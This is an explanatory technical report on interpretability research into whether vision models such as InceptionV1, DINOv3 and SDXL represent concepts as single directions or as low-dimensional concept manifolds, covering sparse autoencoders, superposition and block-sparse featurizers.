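# Concept manifolds in vision models: single directions or low-dimensional regions

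## Directions, subspaces and manifolds inside a vision model

A vision model is a neural network that takes in images or produces them. Much of the work of interpretability researchers consists of matching patterns in a network's internal numbers to concepts, which are properties of the input such as "dog", "curve at 40 degrees" or "in shadow". They usually treat a concept as a single direction in the space of those numbers, with one number for how strongly it is present. Several papers from 2025 and 2026, most by researchers at the interpretability company Goodfire and their academic collaborators, argue that many visual concepts instead fill a small region with its own coordinates, which these researchers call a concept manifold.

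Fel, Kowal and Byun, in *Uncovering Neural Geometry in Vision Models With Block-Sparse Featurizers*, use trees to illustrate how a single concept can vary along several axes. A tree can be a sapling or a redwood, green or bare, a birch or a willow, and a single number for "how much tree" loses all of that variation. They also grant that the single-direction assumption has worked surprisingly well, since a straight line is about the simplest building block and is easy to compute with.

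### Activations, patches and the models that recur

A network processes an image in layers, each of which computes new numbers from the ones it receives. An activation is the vector (list of numbers) that a layer produces for an image or part of one, and d is the number of entries in that vector.

InceptionV1 is a convenient example. *Going deeper with convolutions* (Szegedy, Liu and colleagues, 2014) introduced this 22-layer network, under the name GoogLeNet, to sort photographs into 1,000 categories. It is convolutional, meaning that it applies the same small filters at every position of the image. The stage labelled 3b outputs a 28 by 28 grid with 480 numbers, called neurons, at each position. One photograph therefore yields 784 activations at that stage, each with d = 480 and describing one neighbourhood of the picture.

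DINOv2 and DINOv3 are vision transformers, which cut an image into square patches and keep one vector per patch. Each layer updates these vectors with information from the other patches. Both models are self-supervised, meaning they learn from images without labels. Oquab, Darcet and colleagues (2023) trained DINOv2 on 142 million curated images. They trained a "student" network to match the output of a "teacher", both for different crops of the same image and for patches hidden from the student. For DINOv3, Siméoni, Vo and colleagues (2025) scaled this method up to a model with 6.7 billion parameters and a main training set of 1,689 million images, then trained smaller networks to imitate the large one. Of these smaller networks, ViT-B matters most for concept manifolds. It has 86 million parameters according to *UltraBench 2* (2026), a benchmark of vision models on ultrasound. DINOv3's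 patches are 16 pixels on a side, so a 256-by-256-pixel image gives 256 patch activations.

SDXL is an open diffusion model that generates images from text. It starts from noise and removes the noise in steps, guided by a written prompt. Its main network has 2.6 billion parameters and works on a compressed version of the image (Podell, English and colleagues, 2023, *SDXL*). The model is useful for interpretability because a researcher can alter an activation partway through generation and look at the resulting image.

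*Structuring Sparsity* (Fel, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) is the central study of concept manifolds in vision models. It searches for them in InceptionV1, in the patch activations of DINOv3's ViT-B (mostly its final layer) and in SDXL.

### One angle, two coordinates

An activation with d numbers is a point in d-dimensional space. A direction is a fixed vector v in that space, which can be scaled to length one. If a direction represents a concept, the concept adds s·v to the activation, and only its strength s can vary.

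Curve orientation does not fit this easily. An orientation is an angle θ between 0 and 360 degrees, and 359 degrees lies right next to 0, whereas the two ends of a line are as far apart as they can be. Suppose that a model uses two perpendicular directions, u₁ and u₂, and adds

m(θ) = cos θ · u₁ + sin θ · u₂

for a curve at angle θ. As the curve turns, m(θ) travels round a circle. All the combinations of u₁ and u₂ together make up a subspace, here a flat plane, and the circle lies inside it. The circle itself is a manifold: a set that looks like ordinary flat space (in this case a line) when one zooms in far enough on any of its points.

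The intrinsic dimension of a manifold is the number of coordinates needed to locate a point on it, which is 1 for the circle (the angle). The ambient dimension is the dimension of the smallest subspace that contains the manifold, which is 2 for the circle.

No single direction is enough to recover the angle. Measuring the activation along u₁ gives cos θ, and cos 40° and cos 320° are both about 0.77, so a reading of 0.77 fits two orientations. Rotating the measuring direction by some angle φ gives cos(θ − φ), which is the same for two orientations equally far on either side of φ. The reading also changes little near its peak, where a turn of 10 degrees lowers it by about 1.5 percent. A single direction can still detect curves near one orientation, but identifying which orientation is present takes both coordinates.

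The gap between a manifold's intrinsic dimension and the dimension of the subspace it spans can be much wider than in the circle. *A Deeper Analysis of Block-Sparse Featurizers* (Jerpelea, 2026) illustrates a concept manifold with a helix, which needs one coordinate but spans three dimensions. If the model also added cos 2θ and sin 2θ to the circle along two further directions, orientation would span four dimensions while remaining a single angle, and each further pair would add two more. Because a low intrinsic dimension does not guarantee that a concept fits in a small subspace, Fel and colleagues treat this as an extra assumption about each concept.

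### Superposition, and how a sparse autoencoder works

A space of d dimensions has room for only d mutually perpendicular directions, and a model trained on a billion photographs presumably represents far more than d concepts. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) showed that a network can represent more concepts than it has dimensions, which is called superposition. They trained a very small network to compress five features (roughly what this report calls concepts) of varying importance into two dimensions and then reconstruct them. When the features were nearly always active, the network gave perpendicular directions to the two most important and dropped the other three. When features were absent 80 percent of the time, it kept four, arranged in opposite pairs. At 90 percent, it kept all five, arranged in a pentagon.

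Features with overlapping directions interfere with each other. Neighbours in a regular pentagon are 72 degrees apart, so a feature at strength 1 also produces a reading of about 0.31 along each neighbour. A cutoff that sets small and negative readings to zero removes this false signal when few features are active together, but not when many are. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), therefore includes the decoder in its definition of superposition. Features are in superposition if their directions overlap and a single decoder of a stated kind can still read each of them to a stated accuracy. The kind of decoder makes a large difference. When two features share one dimension, a decoder with a cutoff recovers both almost perfectly as they become rare, while every purely linear decoder leaves at least half the variance of each unexplained.

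Manifolds can be superposed in the same way. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) defines manifolds as superposed when the dimensions of their subspaces add up to more than d. At the InceptionV1 stage with d = 480, 161 three-dimensional concepts would exceed that limit.

If concepts overlap like this, single neurons make poor units of analysis, because many of them respond to unrelated mixtures. The most widely used tool for separating the mixture is the sparse autoencoder, or SAE, a small second network that researchers train on the activations of the first. Its encoder multiplies an activation x by a matrix and sets negative results to zero, which gives a code z of c numbers, with c usually well above d. A sparsity rule keeps nearly all of those numbers at zero, either through a penalty during training or by allowing at most k of them to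 differ from zero. The decoder consists of c fixed directions of length one, called atoms, and rebuilds the activation as a sum of the active ones:

x̂ = z₁D₁ + z₂D₂ + … + z_cD_c

Training adjusts the encoder and atoms together to make the reconstruction error ‖x − x̂‖² small over a large collection of activations. In one synthetic benchmark, Bhalla and colleagues trained an SAE with 512 atoms and a sparsity level of k = 4 on activations of length 128. SAE training uses no labels, so a researcher afterwards looks at the inputs on which an atom is most active and tries to name it.

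The linear representation hypothesis is the claim that an activation is a sum of a few scaled concept directions. This hypothesis is built into the design of an SAE, since each atom contributes one direction and one number. A featurizer is any method that splits activations into parts meant to be interpretable, and a block-sparse featurizer uses small subspaces where an SAE uses atoms.

A low reconstruction error is weaker evidence than it looks. Shi and colleagues cite a result in which SAEs whose atoms stayed close to their random starting positions came close to fully trained SAEs on several common evaluations. Bhalla and colleagues point out that if an SAE reconstructs activations well, its code must preserve whatever shape they have, curved or straight. But good reconstruction doesn't show whether the code arranges that shape so that a person can find it.

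### Three things called a manifold

Research on vision already used the word "manifold" in two other ways, both close enough to the present one to cause confusion.

In one sense, "manifold" refers to the set of natural images. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels consists of 150,528 numbers, and almost every combination of values looks like noise. The small fraction that look like photographs make up the manifold. Fel and colleagues use the term in this sense when they warn that pushing an image generator's activations in an arbitrary direction could move its output off the manifold and degrade the picture.

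The other comes from neuroscience. Cohen, Chung and colleagues (2020), in *Separability and geometry of object manifolds in deep neural networks*, define an object manifold as the collection of responses that a population of neurons, real or artificial, gives to one object under varying conditions. The manifold for a dog includes every response to it, whether it is near or far, lit from the left or the right. Varying the stimulus spreads the responses out, which Chung and Abbott (2021), in *Neural population geometry*, illustrate with orientation. Researchers use this definition to study classification, in particular whether a flat boundary can separate the dog responses from the cat responses. Cohen and colleagues measured the manifolds of image categories in AlexNet, an early convolutional classifier. The manifolds' effective dimension fell from above 80 in the early layers to about 20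 in the last feature layer, and their radius fell from above 1.4 at the pixels to 0.8. The same network with random weights showed very little improvement, so training accounts for most of the effect.

Bhalla and colleagues and Fel and colleagues both model an activation as a sum of contributions from the few concepts present. In this model, a concept manifold is the set of points that one concept's contribution takes across all the inputs where the concept occurs. A manifold for shadow would contain one component of the activations for shaded dogs, teapots and walls, whereas the object manifold of a dog contains whole activations, which mix pose, light and background. AlexNet's figure of 20 is therefore not evidence of how many dimensions a single concept needs. The figure is also a specialised quantity, which Cohen and colleagues derive from the points that determine the separating boundary.

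Nobody has established that concept manifolds are manifolds in the strict mathematical sense. Bhalla and colleagues say in a footnote that the word is "partly convention" and partly hope. They observe curved, low-dimensional structures on which activations appear to lie, adopt the strict definition as a working assumption, and leave open whether the name will be kept. Fel and colleagues likewise offer the sum of manifolds as a hypothesised model, without claiming that real activations fit it exactly.

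### What a claim about geometry asserts

Three claims are easy to confuse: that representing a concept takes several dimensions, that the representation is curved, and that the model uses its geometry.

A concept can occupy several dimensions without being curved. Suppose that the contribution for a curve in an image also grows with the curve's contrast r, from 0 to 1. The points r·(cos θ, sin θ) then fill the disc inside the circle. The concept has two dimensions by either count, and no single direction captures it, but the disc is flat. A researcher can show that a concept needs several dimensions by counting the directions needed to account for its variation.

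A concept is curved only if its points follow a bent path or surface within their subspace and leave the rest of it empty, as the circle leaves its centre empty. The midpoint of the straight line from 0 to 180 degrees is the centre, which corresponds to no orientation on the circle, so straight-line interpolation leaves the manifold. On the disc, the same midpoint is a valid value that represents a curve with no contrast. A curved concept needs at least two dimensions, but neither the number of dimensions nor the success of a method that fits flat subspaces can show that a concept is curved. The evidence has to come from how the points are distributed inside the subspace.

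Later layers could ignore even a perfect circle in the activations, or use only one of its two coordinates. Shi and colleagues grade claims about features on a scale from presence in the representation to an explanation of the network's computation. Successfully reading a property out of the activations sits near the lower end. Claims near the upper end require intervening on the feature and measuring how the model's behaviour changes. Bhalla and colleagues ran such a test on a language model, Llama 3.1 8B. They moved activations gradually from the average position for "Wednesday" to the one for "Thursday", and the probabilities of the model's output words changed smoothly. This kind of evidence is scarcer for vision models. Fel and colleagues describe everything they did before steering SDXL as "purely statistical", including their work on curves in InceptionV1 and on lighting in DINOv3.

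## The view that a concept is a single direction

The linear representation hypothesis is that a model's activation is a weighted sum of dictionary directions, the same form that an SAE computes: a = z₁D₁ + … + z_cD_c. Almost any large set of directions can rebuild any activation this way, so the precise definition in *Into the Rabbit Hull* (Fel, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a study of DINOv2, includes three conditions. The dictionary is overcomplete, meaning that the number of directions c is much larger than the activation's dimension d. Its directions are nearly perpendicular, so the overlap |Dᵢ · Dⱼ| between any two is at most a small number ε. The code is sparse, meaning that at most k of the strengths z differ from zero, with k much smaller than c.

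The view that a concept is a single direction is a claim about how a model stores concepts. The forum discussion of *The strong feature hypothesis could be wrong* concerns a stronger claim, that researchers can usefully break down any mechanism in a model into such directions. The claim about storage could be true even if the stronger claim is false.

### Why single directions are attractive

If every concept adds its own vector, a model can represent a red square as the sum of the vectors for "red" and "square", without a separate vector for red squares. It can represent all 100 combinations of ten colours and ten shapes with 20 vectors.

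Reading a concept back out is just as cheap. A linear probe is a classifier that multiplies each entry of an activation by a fixed weight and adds up the results. With the direction D₁ as its weights, the probe returns

D₁ · a = z₁ + Σ zⱼ(D₁ · Dⱼ),

where the sum runs over the other active concepts. That sum is interference, and its size is at most ε times the total strength of those concepts. If ε is 0.05 and ten other concepts are active at strength 1, the reading is off by at most 0.5, and usually by much less because overlaps of opposite sign cancel. Later layers can read the concept in the same way, since multiplying by weights is most of what they do.

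A single direction also lets a researcher adjust a concept with one number. Adding a multiple of D₁ to the activation changes the strength of that concept and barely affects the others. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) notes that researchers have used linear features to build causal explanations of how language models write poems and answer basic questions.

Finally, directions are easy to count and label. In *From Colors to Classes*, Dorszewski, Tětková and colleagues (2025) labelled single neurons, which are directions along one coordinate axis. They studied four vision transformers, each with 12 layers of 768 neurons, and matched the images that most excited each neuron against 20,000 common English words. Discarding the weaker matches left 310 to 330 labelled neurons per layer. Early layers had fewer than 100 distinct labels and late layers had about twice as many.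 Colours dominated the first layer and were almost absent from the last.

A weakness of the count is that it treats all neurons with the same label as one concept. In the first layer of one model, for example, 19 neurons received the label "green". They may be redundant, or they may respond to different greens and together cover a range of colour that no single label describes.

### From concept activation vectors to sparse autoencoders

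Been Kim and colleagues introduced concept activation vectors in 2018. A researcher collects images that show a concept, such as stripes, and a set of random images, then trains a linear classifier to separate one layer's activations for the two sets. The concept activation vector is the direction perpendicular to the classifier's boundary. The researcher then moves activations slightly along this direction and records how often the model's score for a class such as "zebra" goes up. The method returns a direction for any concept the researcher chooses, so it cannot show whether the model represents stripes as a single concept.

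Sparse autoencoders find the directions first, and researchers name them afterwards. *Into the Rabbit Hull* reports a dictionary of 32,000 directions for DINOv2. To make the dictionary stable, the researchers required every direction to be a weighted average of real activations. They then checked which directions linear probes relied on for three tasks. Classification used a broad, scattered set, with two directions tending to dominate for each object class. One was active on the object. The other was active everywhere except on the object, but only when the object was in the picture. Segmentation, which divides an image into regions, relied on directions that follow the outlines of objects. Depth estimation relied on directions that respond to perspective lines, shadows and changes in texture.

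These findings are useful because a label such as "outline" is easier to work with than 768 raw numbers. But they don't test the hypothesis, because an SAE can only return single directions. The outline directions overlap with each other more than average, and their variation is concentrated in fewer dimensions than that of a random selection. This suggests they may be parts of one low-dimensional structure.

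In 2025 and 2026, researchers still widely use SAEs on vision models, but Fel and colleagues argue in *Structuring Sparsity* that the basic assumption behind SAEs is wrong. *Into the Rabbit Hull*, which also has Thomas Fel as first author, applies the linear representation hypothesis in its first part and questions it in its second.

### An argument from new combinations

The best theoretical argument for linear representations starts from the need for models to recognise familiar things in new combinations. A model trained on many pictures of a cat on a person, but none of a person on a cat, should still recognise the person in a picture of the second kind. Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2026), in *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models*, ask what structure a model's activations must have to make this possible.

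They consider an encoder that turns each image into one vector, and linear probes that read k concepts (shape, colour and so on) from it. They require three properties of the probes. Divisibility means that the probes can assign some region of activation space to every combination of concept values. Transferability means that probes trained on any permitted subset of the combinations classify every combination correctly. Stability means that probes trained on different permitted subsets assign the same probabilities to any given image.

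The theorem covers concepts with two values each. It assumes a fixed encoder and probes trained by gradient descent on the usual cross-entropy loss. The permitted training sets are either all sets of 2^(k−1) + 1 combinations, just over half of the total, or all sets made of one combination plus k others that each differ from it in exactly one concept. With seven concepts, that means 65 or 8 of the 128 combinations. Given all this, the activation for a combination c must be a sum with one fixed vector, or factor, per concept:

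x_c = u₁,c₁ + u₂,c₂ + … + u_k,c_k

The step from one value of a concept to the other, uᵢ,₁ − uᵢ,₀, must also be perpendicular to the corresponding step for every other concept.

The proof relies on a known fact about gradient descent. When a flat boundary can separate the training examples, the probe's boundary tends towards the one with the widest margin, meaning the greatest distance to the nearest examples. Stability requires every training example to lie at that distance, so the probe for shape gives the same score whatever the colour. Its weight vector is therefore perpendicular to the step that changes colour. It is also parallel to the step that changes shape, so the two steps are perpendicular. Uselis and colleagues also prove the converse, that activations with this structure meet all three demands in the same setting.

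The result depends heavily on the assumption of stability. Without it, Uselis and colleagues constructed activations that linear probes classify perfectly but that sums of factors fit badly. In one case, the sums explained only 32 percent of the variance. They describe stability as an idealisation that real training may satisfy only approximately.

The theorem supports linear structure among a moderate number of concepts that combine freely, but it does not extend to the overcomplete dictionaries that SAEs learn. This is because linear probes can read every combination of k concepts only if the activation has at least k dimensions. For example, three two-valued concepts have eight combinations, but three lines divide a plane into at most seven regions. An encoder with d = 768 can therefore support at most 768 freely combinable concepts, far fewer than a dictionary of 32,000 entries. Superposition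 fits in more concepts by giving up most combinations and relying on only a few concepts being present at once.

### How closely trained models fit

Uselis and colleagues then measured how closely existing models match this structure. They used DINOv1 to DINOv3 and several families trained on captioned images (CLIP, OpenCLIP, MetaCLIP and SigLIP). The main datasets contain every combination of a few labelled concepts.

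| Dataset | Images | Concepts, with number of values |
|---|---|---|
| dSprites (simple flat shapes) | 180,000 | colour 10, shape 3, size 6, orientation 10, horizontal position 10, vertical position 10 |
| MPI3D (photographs of an object on a robot arm) | 64,800 | object colour 6, object shape 6, object size 2, camera height 3, background colour 3, horizontal axis 10, vertical axis 10 |
| PUG-Animal (rendered animals) | 39,168 | animal 68, background 64, size 3, texture 3 |

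If activations on dSprites were perfectly additive, 49 factors would generate all 180,000 of them. To estimate the factor for "red", Uselis and colleagues averaged the activations of all red images, which cancels out shape, size and position. They rebuilt each activation from its factors and computed R², the share of variance that the rebuilt version explains. Before doing so, they kept only the part of each activation that linear probes use and rescaled it so that every direction had equal variance. In a constructed example where the representation contained no trace of one of two concepts, R² was 0.99 without the rescaling and 0.56 with it.

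Trained models had an R² between 0.4 and 0.6, against 0.12 to 0.42 for the random baseline. The additive structure is real, but it does not account for around half of the relevant variance, which is spread over many dimensions with no obvious pattern. Models with a higher R² were also better at classifying combinations absent from their probes' training data, whether that data covered 0.1 percent or 99.9 percent of the combinations. This is a correlation across models, and better training could improve both without one causing the other.

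The evidence supported the perpendicularity prediction more strongly. Uselis and colleagues measured the absolute cosine between factors, which is 0 for perpendicular vectors and 1 for parallel ones. For factors from different concepts, it averaged 0.09 to 0.12 in trained models and 0.32 in an untrained one.

Factors from the same concept averaged 0.53 to 0.55, which fits poorly with the idea that each concept has one direction. The average would be 1 if all of a concept's values lay on a single line, and a little over 0.6 if they were spaced evenly around a circle. However, it mixes ordered concepts like size with long lists like the 68 animals, so it is better to look at concepts one at a time.

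Uselis and colleagues counted the perpendicular directions needed to capture 95 percent of the variance among a concept's factors. In OpenCLIP's ViT-L/14, the six values of size in dSprites needed one direction. Vertical position in the same dataset followed an almost straight path, and orientation followed a smooth, gently bent curve in a plane. The ten values of the vertical axis in MPI3D needed four directions, even though a single number specifies the axis position. Across models, ordered and continuous concepts needed at most four directions and often no more than two, while unordered concepts such as animal and background needed more. DINOv3 showed the same tendency on dSprites, usually with fewer directions.

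The orientation result is weaker evidence for a nearly straight line than it seems, because the experiment used only angles from 0 to 90 degrees. If orientation followed the circle (cos θ, sin θ), a single direction would still capture about 96 percent of the variance across ten evenly spaced angles in that range, enough to pass the 95 percent threshold. Over the whole circle, it would capture half the variance.

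None of this contradicts the theorem, which is about how different concepts combine. When each concept has only two values, the question of how those values are arranged doesn't arise, because two points always lie on a line. For concepts with more values, Uselis and colleagues extend the condition to require that steps within one concept be perpendicular to steps within another, but they do not restrict how values of the same concept, such as "red" and "blue", are arranged relative to each other. For example, a model could represent hue as a circle in one plane and orientation as a circle in a second plane perpendicular to it. The sum of the two contributions would satisfy the extended condition exactly, yet neither concept would be a single direction.

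### Linear read-outs for shadow and lighting

Lighting is an important test case because researchers had evidence about it from linear classifiers before anyone described it as a manifold. In *A General Protocol to Probe Large Vision Models for 3D Physical Understanding*, Zhan, Zheng and colleagues (2023) trained linear classifiers on the activations of several models, including Stable Diffusion, an image generator of the same kind as SDXL. For shadows, they used photographs in which people had outlined each object and its shadow. They averaged the activations over an object and over a shadow, then trained a classifier to predict whether the shadow belonged to the object.

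The training set had 7,152 pairs and the test set had 2,352. The score was the area under the ROC curve, which is the chance that the classifier ranks a true pair above a false one. Guessing gives 50 percent. DINOv2 scored 95.8, Stable Diffusion 95.4, OpenCLIP 94.9, DINOv1 92.2 and VQGAN, an older generator, 89.0. The same method did worse at telling whether two regions were made of the same material, where Stable Diffusion scored 83.6.

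The result shows that information useful for matching shadows to objects is easy to extract from the activations, but it does not establish that there is a shadow direction. The classifier's input was |v_A − v_B|, the difference between the two regions' activations with every entry made positive, and taking absolute values is not a linear operation. The experiment also tested a relation between two regions, whereas "in shadow" is a property of one. Finally, an object tends to touch its own shadow, and neighbouring regions often have similar activations, so some of the score may reflect how close the regions are.

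Work on generators came closer to literal directions. Zhan and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Bhattad and colleagues, who searched a trained StyleGAN, an earlier type of image generator, for offsets that yield maps of depth, surface colour and shading. Adding a fixed offset means moving along a direction, so a successful offset shows that one direction is enough for that effect. It doesn't show whether other changes in lighting, such as moving the lamp or softening its light, would need their own directions.

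*Into the Rabbit Hull* later found two groups of SAE directions that respond to lighting. Some of the depth directions respond to cast shadows and soft gradients of light, though most depth directions respond to a mixture of cues. Other directions respond to the illumination of the whole scene and are active only on DINOv2's register tokens, which are extra vectors that belong to no particular patch. More recently, *Shedding Light* (2026) tested the images that generators produce. It had 16 models paint grey and chrome spheres into existing images, and used the shading on the spheres to judge how well each model had followed the light in the scene. A model could do well on that test with any internal geometry.

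### Whether several dimensions are just several concepts

Defenders of single directions can answer examples like the orientation circle by treating the plane's two directions as two concepts, which is always possible algebraically. Chris Olah gives a more interesting version of this reply in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024). If we fix an orientation, say 40 degrees, and vary only its intensity, the contributions lie on a ray from the origin. That ray is a one-dimensional feature with a constant meaning, and the whole manifold is a continuous collection of such rays. On this account, linear probes work even when a concept has several dimensions, because testing for one fixed property requires only one ray.

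Olah leaves open the possibility that multi-dimensional features are real. He separates two claims that *Toy Models of Superposition* had treated as one: that features are one-dimensional, and that they combine by addition and grow stronger by scaling. He thinks the second matters far more, since most interpretability work could adapt to multi-dimensional features with little change. He suggests that continuity favours treating several directions as one feature, for instance if a model places "midnight on Tuesday" between Tuesday and Wednesday. A privileged basis, meaning a set of axes that describes the feature particularly naturally, would favour splitting it up.

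Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, propose a statistical test for whether a multi-dimensional feature can be reduced to simpler ones. A feature is reducible if some rotation and shift of its coordinates splits it either into statistically independent parts, as latitude and longitude might be, or into cases that never occur together, such as dog breeds that each have their own axis. Otherwise, it is irreducibly multi-dimensional. Engels and colleagues found circles for the days of the week and the months in two language models, and interventions on Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B indicated that these models use such circles for calendar arithmetic.

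The orientation circle passes this test as a genuine two-dimensional feature if all angles occur about equally often. If the first coordinate is 0.77, the second must be 0.64 or −0.64, so the coordinates are not independent. Rotating the axes gives the same circle, so it can't make them independent. The circle isn't a mixture either, because a sizeable share of the points would have to lie on a straight line, and a line meets a circle at most twice. The shape itself doesn't favor any pair of axes. The reply also removes most of the appeal of single directions. To turn a curve from 40 to 50 degrees, a researcher has to lower one coordinate by 0.12 and raise the other by the same amount, and neither coordinate has a natural name.

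Hue is less clear-cut. Suppose a model stores colour in a plane with a red–green axis and a blue–yellow axis, like those in standard theories of human colour vision. Hue is then the angle around the centre, and saturation is the distance from it. Fully saturated colours form a circle, so the result is the same as for orientation. But photographs contain many greys and muted tones, which fill in the middle of the plane. If the points followed a two-dimensional bell curve, colour would count as reducible under the test, because a suitable rotation always makes the coordinates of a bell curve independent. The result therefore depends on the images as well as the model. The two axes also have recognisable meanings, so it would be reasonable to describe colour as two one-dimensional concepts, although hue on its own would still need both axes.

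A little evidence comes from DINOv3. When Uselis and colleagues plotted its activations for dSprites squares at one height, colour varied between orange and blue along a nearly constant direction. That fits a single colour direction, but it also fits a circle seen from the side, since orange and blue are nearly opposite in hue. Deciding between the two would require knowing whether green and purple fall on the line or on either side of it.

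## The view that a concept is a curved region inside a small subspace

A circle of orientations does not fit the linear representation hypothesis, but a small change makes room for it. The change is to keep the sum and replace each scaled direction with a point on a manifold. Bhalla and colleagues call this model of activations the additive mixture of manifolds. A network has many concept manifolds, any one input makes only a few of them active, and the activation is

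x = m₁ + m₂ + … + m_k,

with one point from each of the k active manifolds. For a patch that shows a curve in shadow, one term might be a point on the circle of orientations and another a point on a manifold for shadow. Inactive manifolds add nothing.

The Minkowski sum of several sets is the set of all the points you can get by adding one point from each. If orientation and hue are circles in perpendicular planes, their sum is the surface of a doughnut, with one angle from each circle as its coordinates. No point on that surface lies on either circle, so a researcher who plotted the activations of coloured curves would see neither concept on its own. Fel and colleagues note that standard manifold-learning methods run into this problem. These methods are designed to recover a single manifold, so they return the doughnut, not the two circles.

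The linear representation hypothesis is the special case in which every manifold is a ray, so each term is one direction scaled by a strength. Any activations that fit the linear hypothesis also fit the additive mixture, so a good fit alone is not evidence for the more general model over the linear one. The extra freedom is justified only if it brings some other benefit, such as concepts that are easier to interpret or a shorter description of the activations.

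Recovering the terms of the sum means finding which manifolds are active and where on each one the activation lies. Fel and colleagues argue that a sparsity rule should limit only how many manifolds are active. For example, an SAE whose atoms include the two axes of the orientation circle needs one atom for a curve at 0 degrees and two for a curve at 40 degrees, even though neither curve is a simpler concept.

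### From a sum of manifolds to block sparsity

To turn the additive mixture into a method, Fel and colleagues add the assumption that each manifold lies in a subspace of b dimensions, with b much smaller than d. They choose b perpendicular directions of length one for each subspace g and stack them as the rows of a matrix D_g. Every point on the manifold then has b coordinates, z_g, and equals z_g D_g. With some noise ε, whose variance is σ² in every entry, the activation becomes

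x = Σ z_g D_g + ε,

where the sum runs over all G subspaces and z_g is zero for the inactive ones. The group of b coordinates that belongs to one subspace is a block.

Proponents of this view expect small subspaces because concepts that are active together can interfere if their subspaces overlap. If k concepts are active together and each spans b dimensions, their subspaces can avoid overlapping only if kb is at most d, the dimension of the model's representation space. In a model with d = 768 and 32 active concepts, that allows up to 24 dimensions each. This argument is about what would be efficient for a network, and experiments are needed to determine whether trained networks are organized this way.

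The subspaces also all pass through the origin, so a constant offset can add a dimension. If every curve, whatever its orientation, adds the same fixed vector to its point on the circle, the contributions are (cos θ, sin θ, 1), which still form a circle but span three dimensions. A block that uses three dimensions may therefore hold a flat circle and an offset.

The derivation is Bayesian. Under the prior, each block is nonzero with probability π, in which case its coordinates are drawn uniformly from a ball B_R of radius R. Otherwise the block is exactly zero. This is called a spike-and-slab prior, where the spike is the probability concentrated at zero and the slab is the uniform distribution over the ball. The goal is to find the most probable code z given the activation x, treating the directions D as known.

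Probabilities multiply, so their logarithms add. With the signs reversed, so that smaller is better, the total has these parts:

- The noise contributes ‖x − zD‖² / 2σ², because it follows a bell curve.
- Each inactive block contributes −log(1 − π).
- Each active block contributes −log π + log vol(B_R), because an even spread over the ball has density 1/vol(B_R) everywhere inside it.

Switching a block on therefore raises the total by log((1 − π)/π · vol(B_R)), whichever block it is and wherever in the ball its coordinates fall. Multiplying everything by σ² and dropping constants leaves the objective

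½‖x − zD‖² + λ · (number of active blocks), with λ = σ² log((1 − π)/π · vol(B_R)).

This is block sparsity, in which a block should be active only if it lowers half the squared error by more than λ. Once a block is active, its coordinates can take any values without further penalty.

To see the effect of grouping, let σ² = 0.1, π = 0.01 and R = 2. The "ball" is a segment of length 4 in one dimension, a disc of area 12.6 in two and a ball of volume 33.5 in three, which gives λ = 0.60, 0.71 and 0.81. A concept that needs three dimensions adds 0.81 to the objective as one block, but 1.79 as three separate directions. An SAE can lower the 1.79 total by using only one direction at a time, each for a different part of the manifold. Fel and colleagues think this is probably why tiling occurs.

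The form of the objective is more trustworthy than the exact value of λ. The formula for λ compares the probability that a block is exactly zero with a density per unit of volume, so λ depends on the units used to measure activations. Fel and colleagues also say that λ grows with the block dimension, which is true only if R is large enough for the volume to grow. The shape of the slab matters little to the argument, since, as they point out, a bell-shaped slab gives the same count of active blocks plus a penalty on the squared size of their codes.

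A more serious limitation is that the derivation assumes that activations are sparse sums of points from small subspaces and that the directions are already known. Under those assumptions, block sparsity is the right way to find the code. But the proof provides no evidence for the additive mixture, which both Goodfire papers assume, and it doesn't show whether training will find the right subspaces. Fel and colleagues suspect that the additive assumption would fail for language and video, where they think applying block sparsity directly would be as poor a match as an SAE is for a mixture of manifolds.

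### Why only the length of a block's code counts

The directions inside a block are arbitrary. A plane has infinitely many pairs of perpendicular axes, and rotating the axes while adjusting the coordinates to match does not move any point. In symbols, z_g D_g = (z_g Qᵀ)(Q D_g) for any rotation Q.

Suppose a block's contribution has coordinates (3, 4). If we rotate the axes so that the first one points along the contribution, the coordinates become (5, 0). An ordinary SAE penalty, which is the sum of the absolute values of the coordinates, falls from 7 to 5, and a penalty that counts non-zero coordinates falls from 2 to 1. Training with either penalty would push the axes towards positions that make the codes look sparse, even though the subspace and the activation stay the same.

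The length of the code, or norm, is √(3² + 4²) = 5 with either pair of axes. Two points in the plane can be rotated into each other exactly when they have the same norm, so a penalty on one block that doesn't change with the choice of axes can depend only on the block's norm. Both the number of blocks with a non-zero norm and the sum of the norms satisfy this condition.

As a result, the individual directions in a trained block mean nothing on their own, unlike the atoms of an SAE. Fel and colleagues use the norm to measure how strongly a concept is present. To find out how the concept varies, they apply principal component analysis to all the contributions that a block makes, which finds the perpendicular axes along which those contributions vary most. They then describe each contribution by its coordinates on those axes. The axes have a stable order, but they may not match properties that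 a person would name.

### The three block-sparse featurizers

Minimising the objective exactly requires trying every possible set of active blocks, which is infeasible when the dictionary has thousands of them. Fel and colleagues propose three approximations. Each has a linear decoder, x̂ = zD, and computes the code z in a single pass without searching.

| Featurizer | Encoder | Which blocks stay active | Constraint | Training loss |
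|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vanilla | its own matrix W, plus a bias | the k with the largest norms | the squared entries of each D_g add up to at most 1 | squared error |
| Grassmannian | the decoder's own directions, times one learned scale γ | the k with the largest norms | the directions in a block are perpendicular and have length one | squared error |
| Group Lasso | its own matrix W, plus a bias | those whose norm exceeds a learned threshold θ_g | every threshold is positive | squared error plus λ times the sum of the norms |

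In the Vanilla version, the encoder and decoder can differ. The constraint caps the size of a block's directions because the selection rule compares the norms of codes across blocks. Doubling a block's directions and halving its code would leave the reconstruction unchanged but halve the code's norm, so without the cap, a block could enter or leave the top k through rescaling alone.

The Grassmannian version is named after the mathematical term for the set of all subspaces of a given dimension. It uses the same directions to encode an activation and to reconstruct it, so the code is z_g = γ x D_gᵀ. The directions gradually drift away from right angles during training, so Fel and colleagues restore the right angles every 20 steps. Sharing the directions also saves space. With G = 32,768, b = 3 and d = 768, the directions take up about 75 million numbers, and Vanilla needs about another 75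 million for its encoder. Fel and colleagues use the Grassmannian version in all their case studies, with b = 3 for most of the work on DINOv3 and b = 16 for curves and for SDXL.

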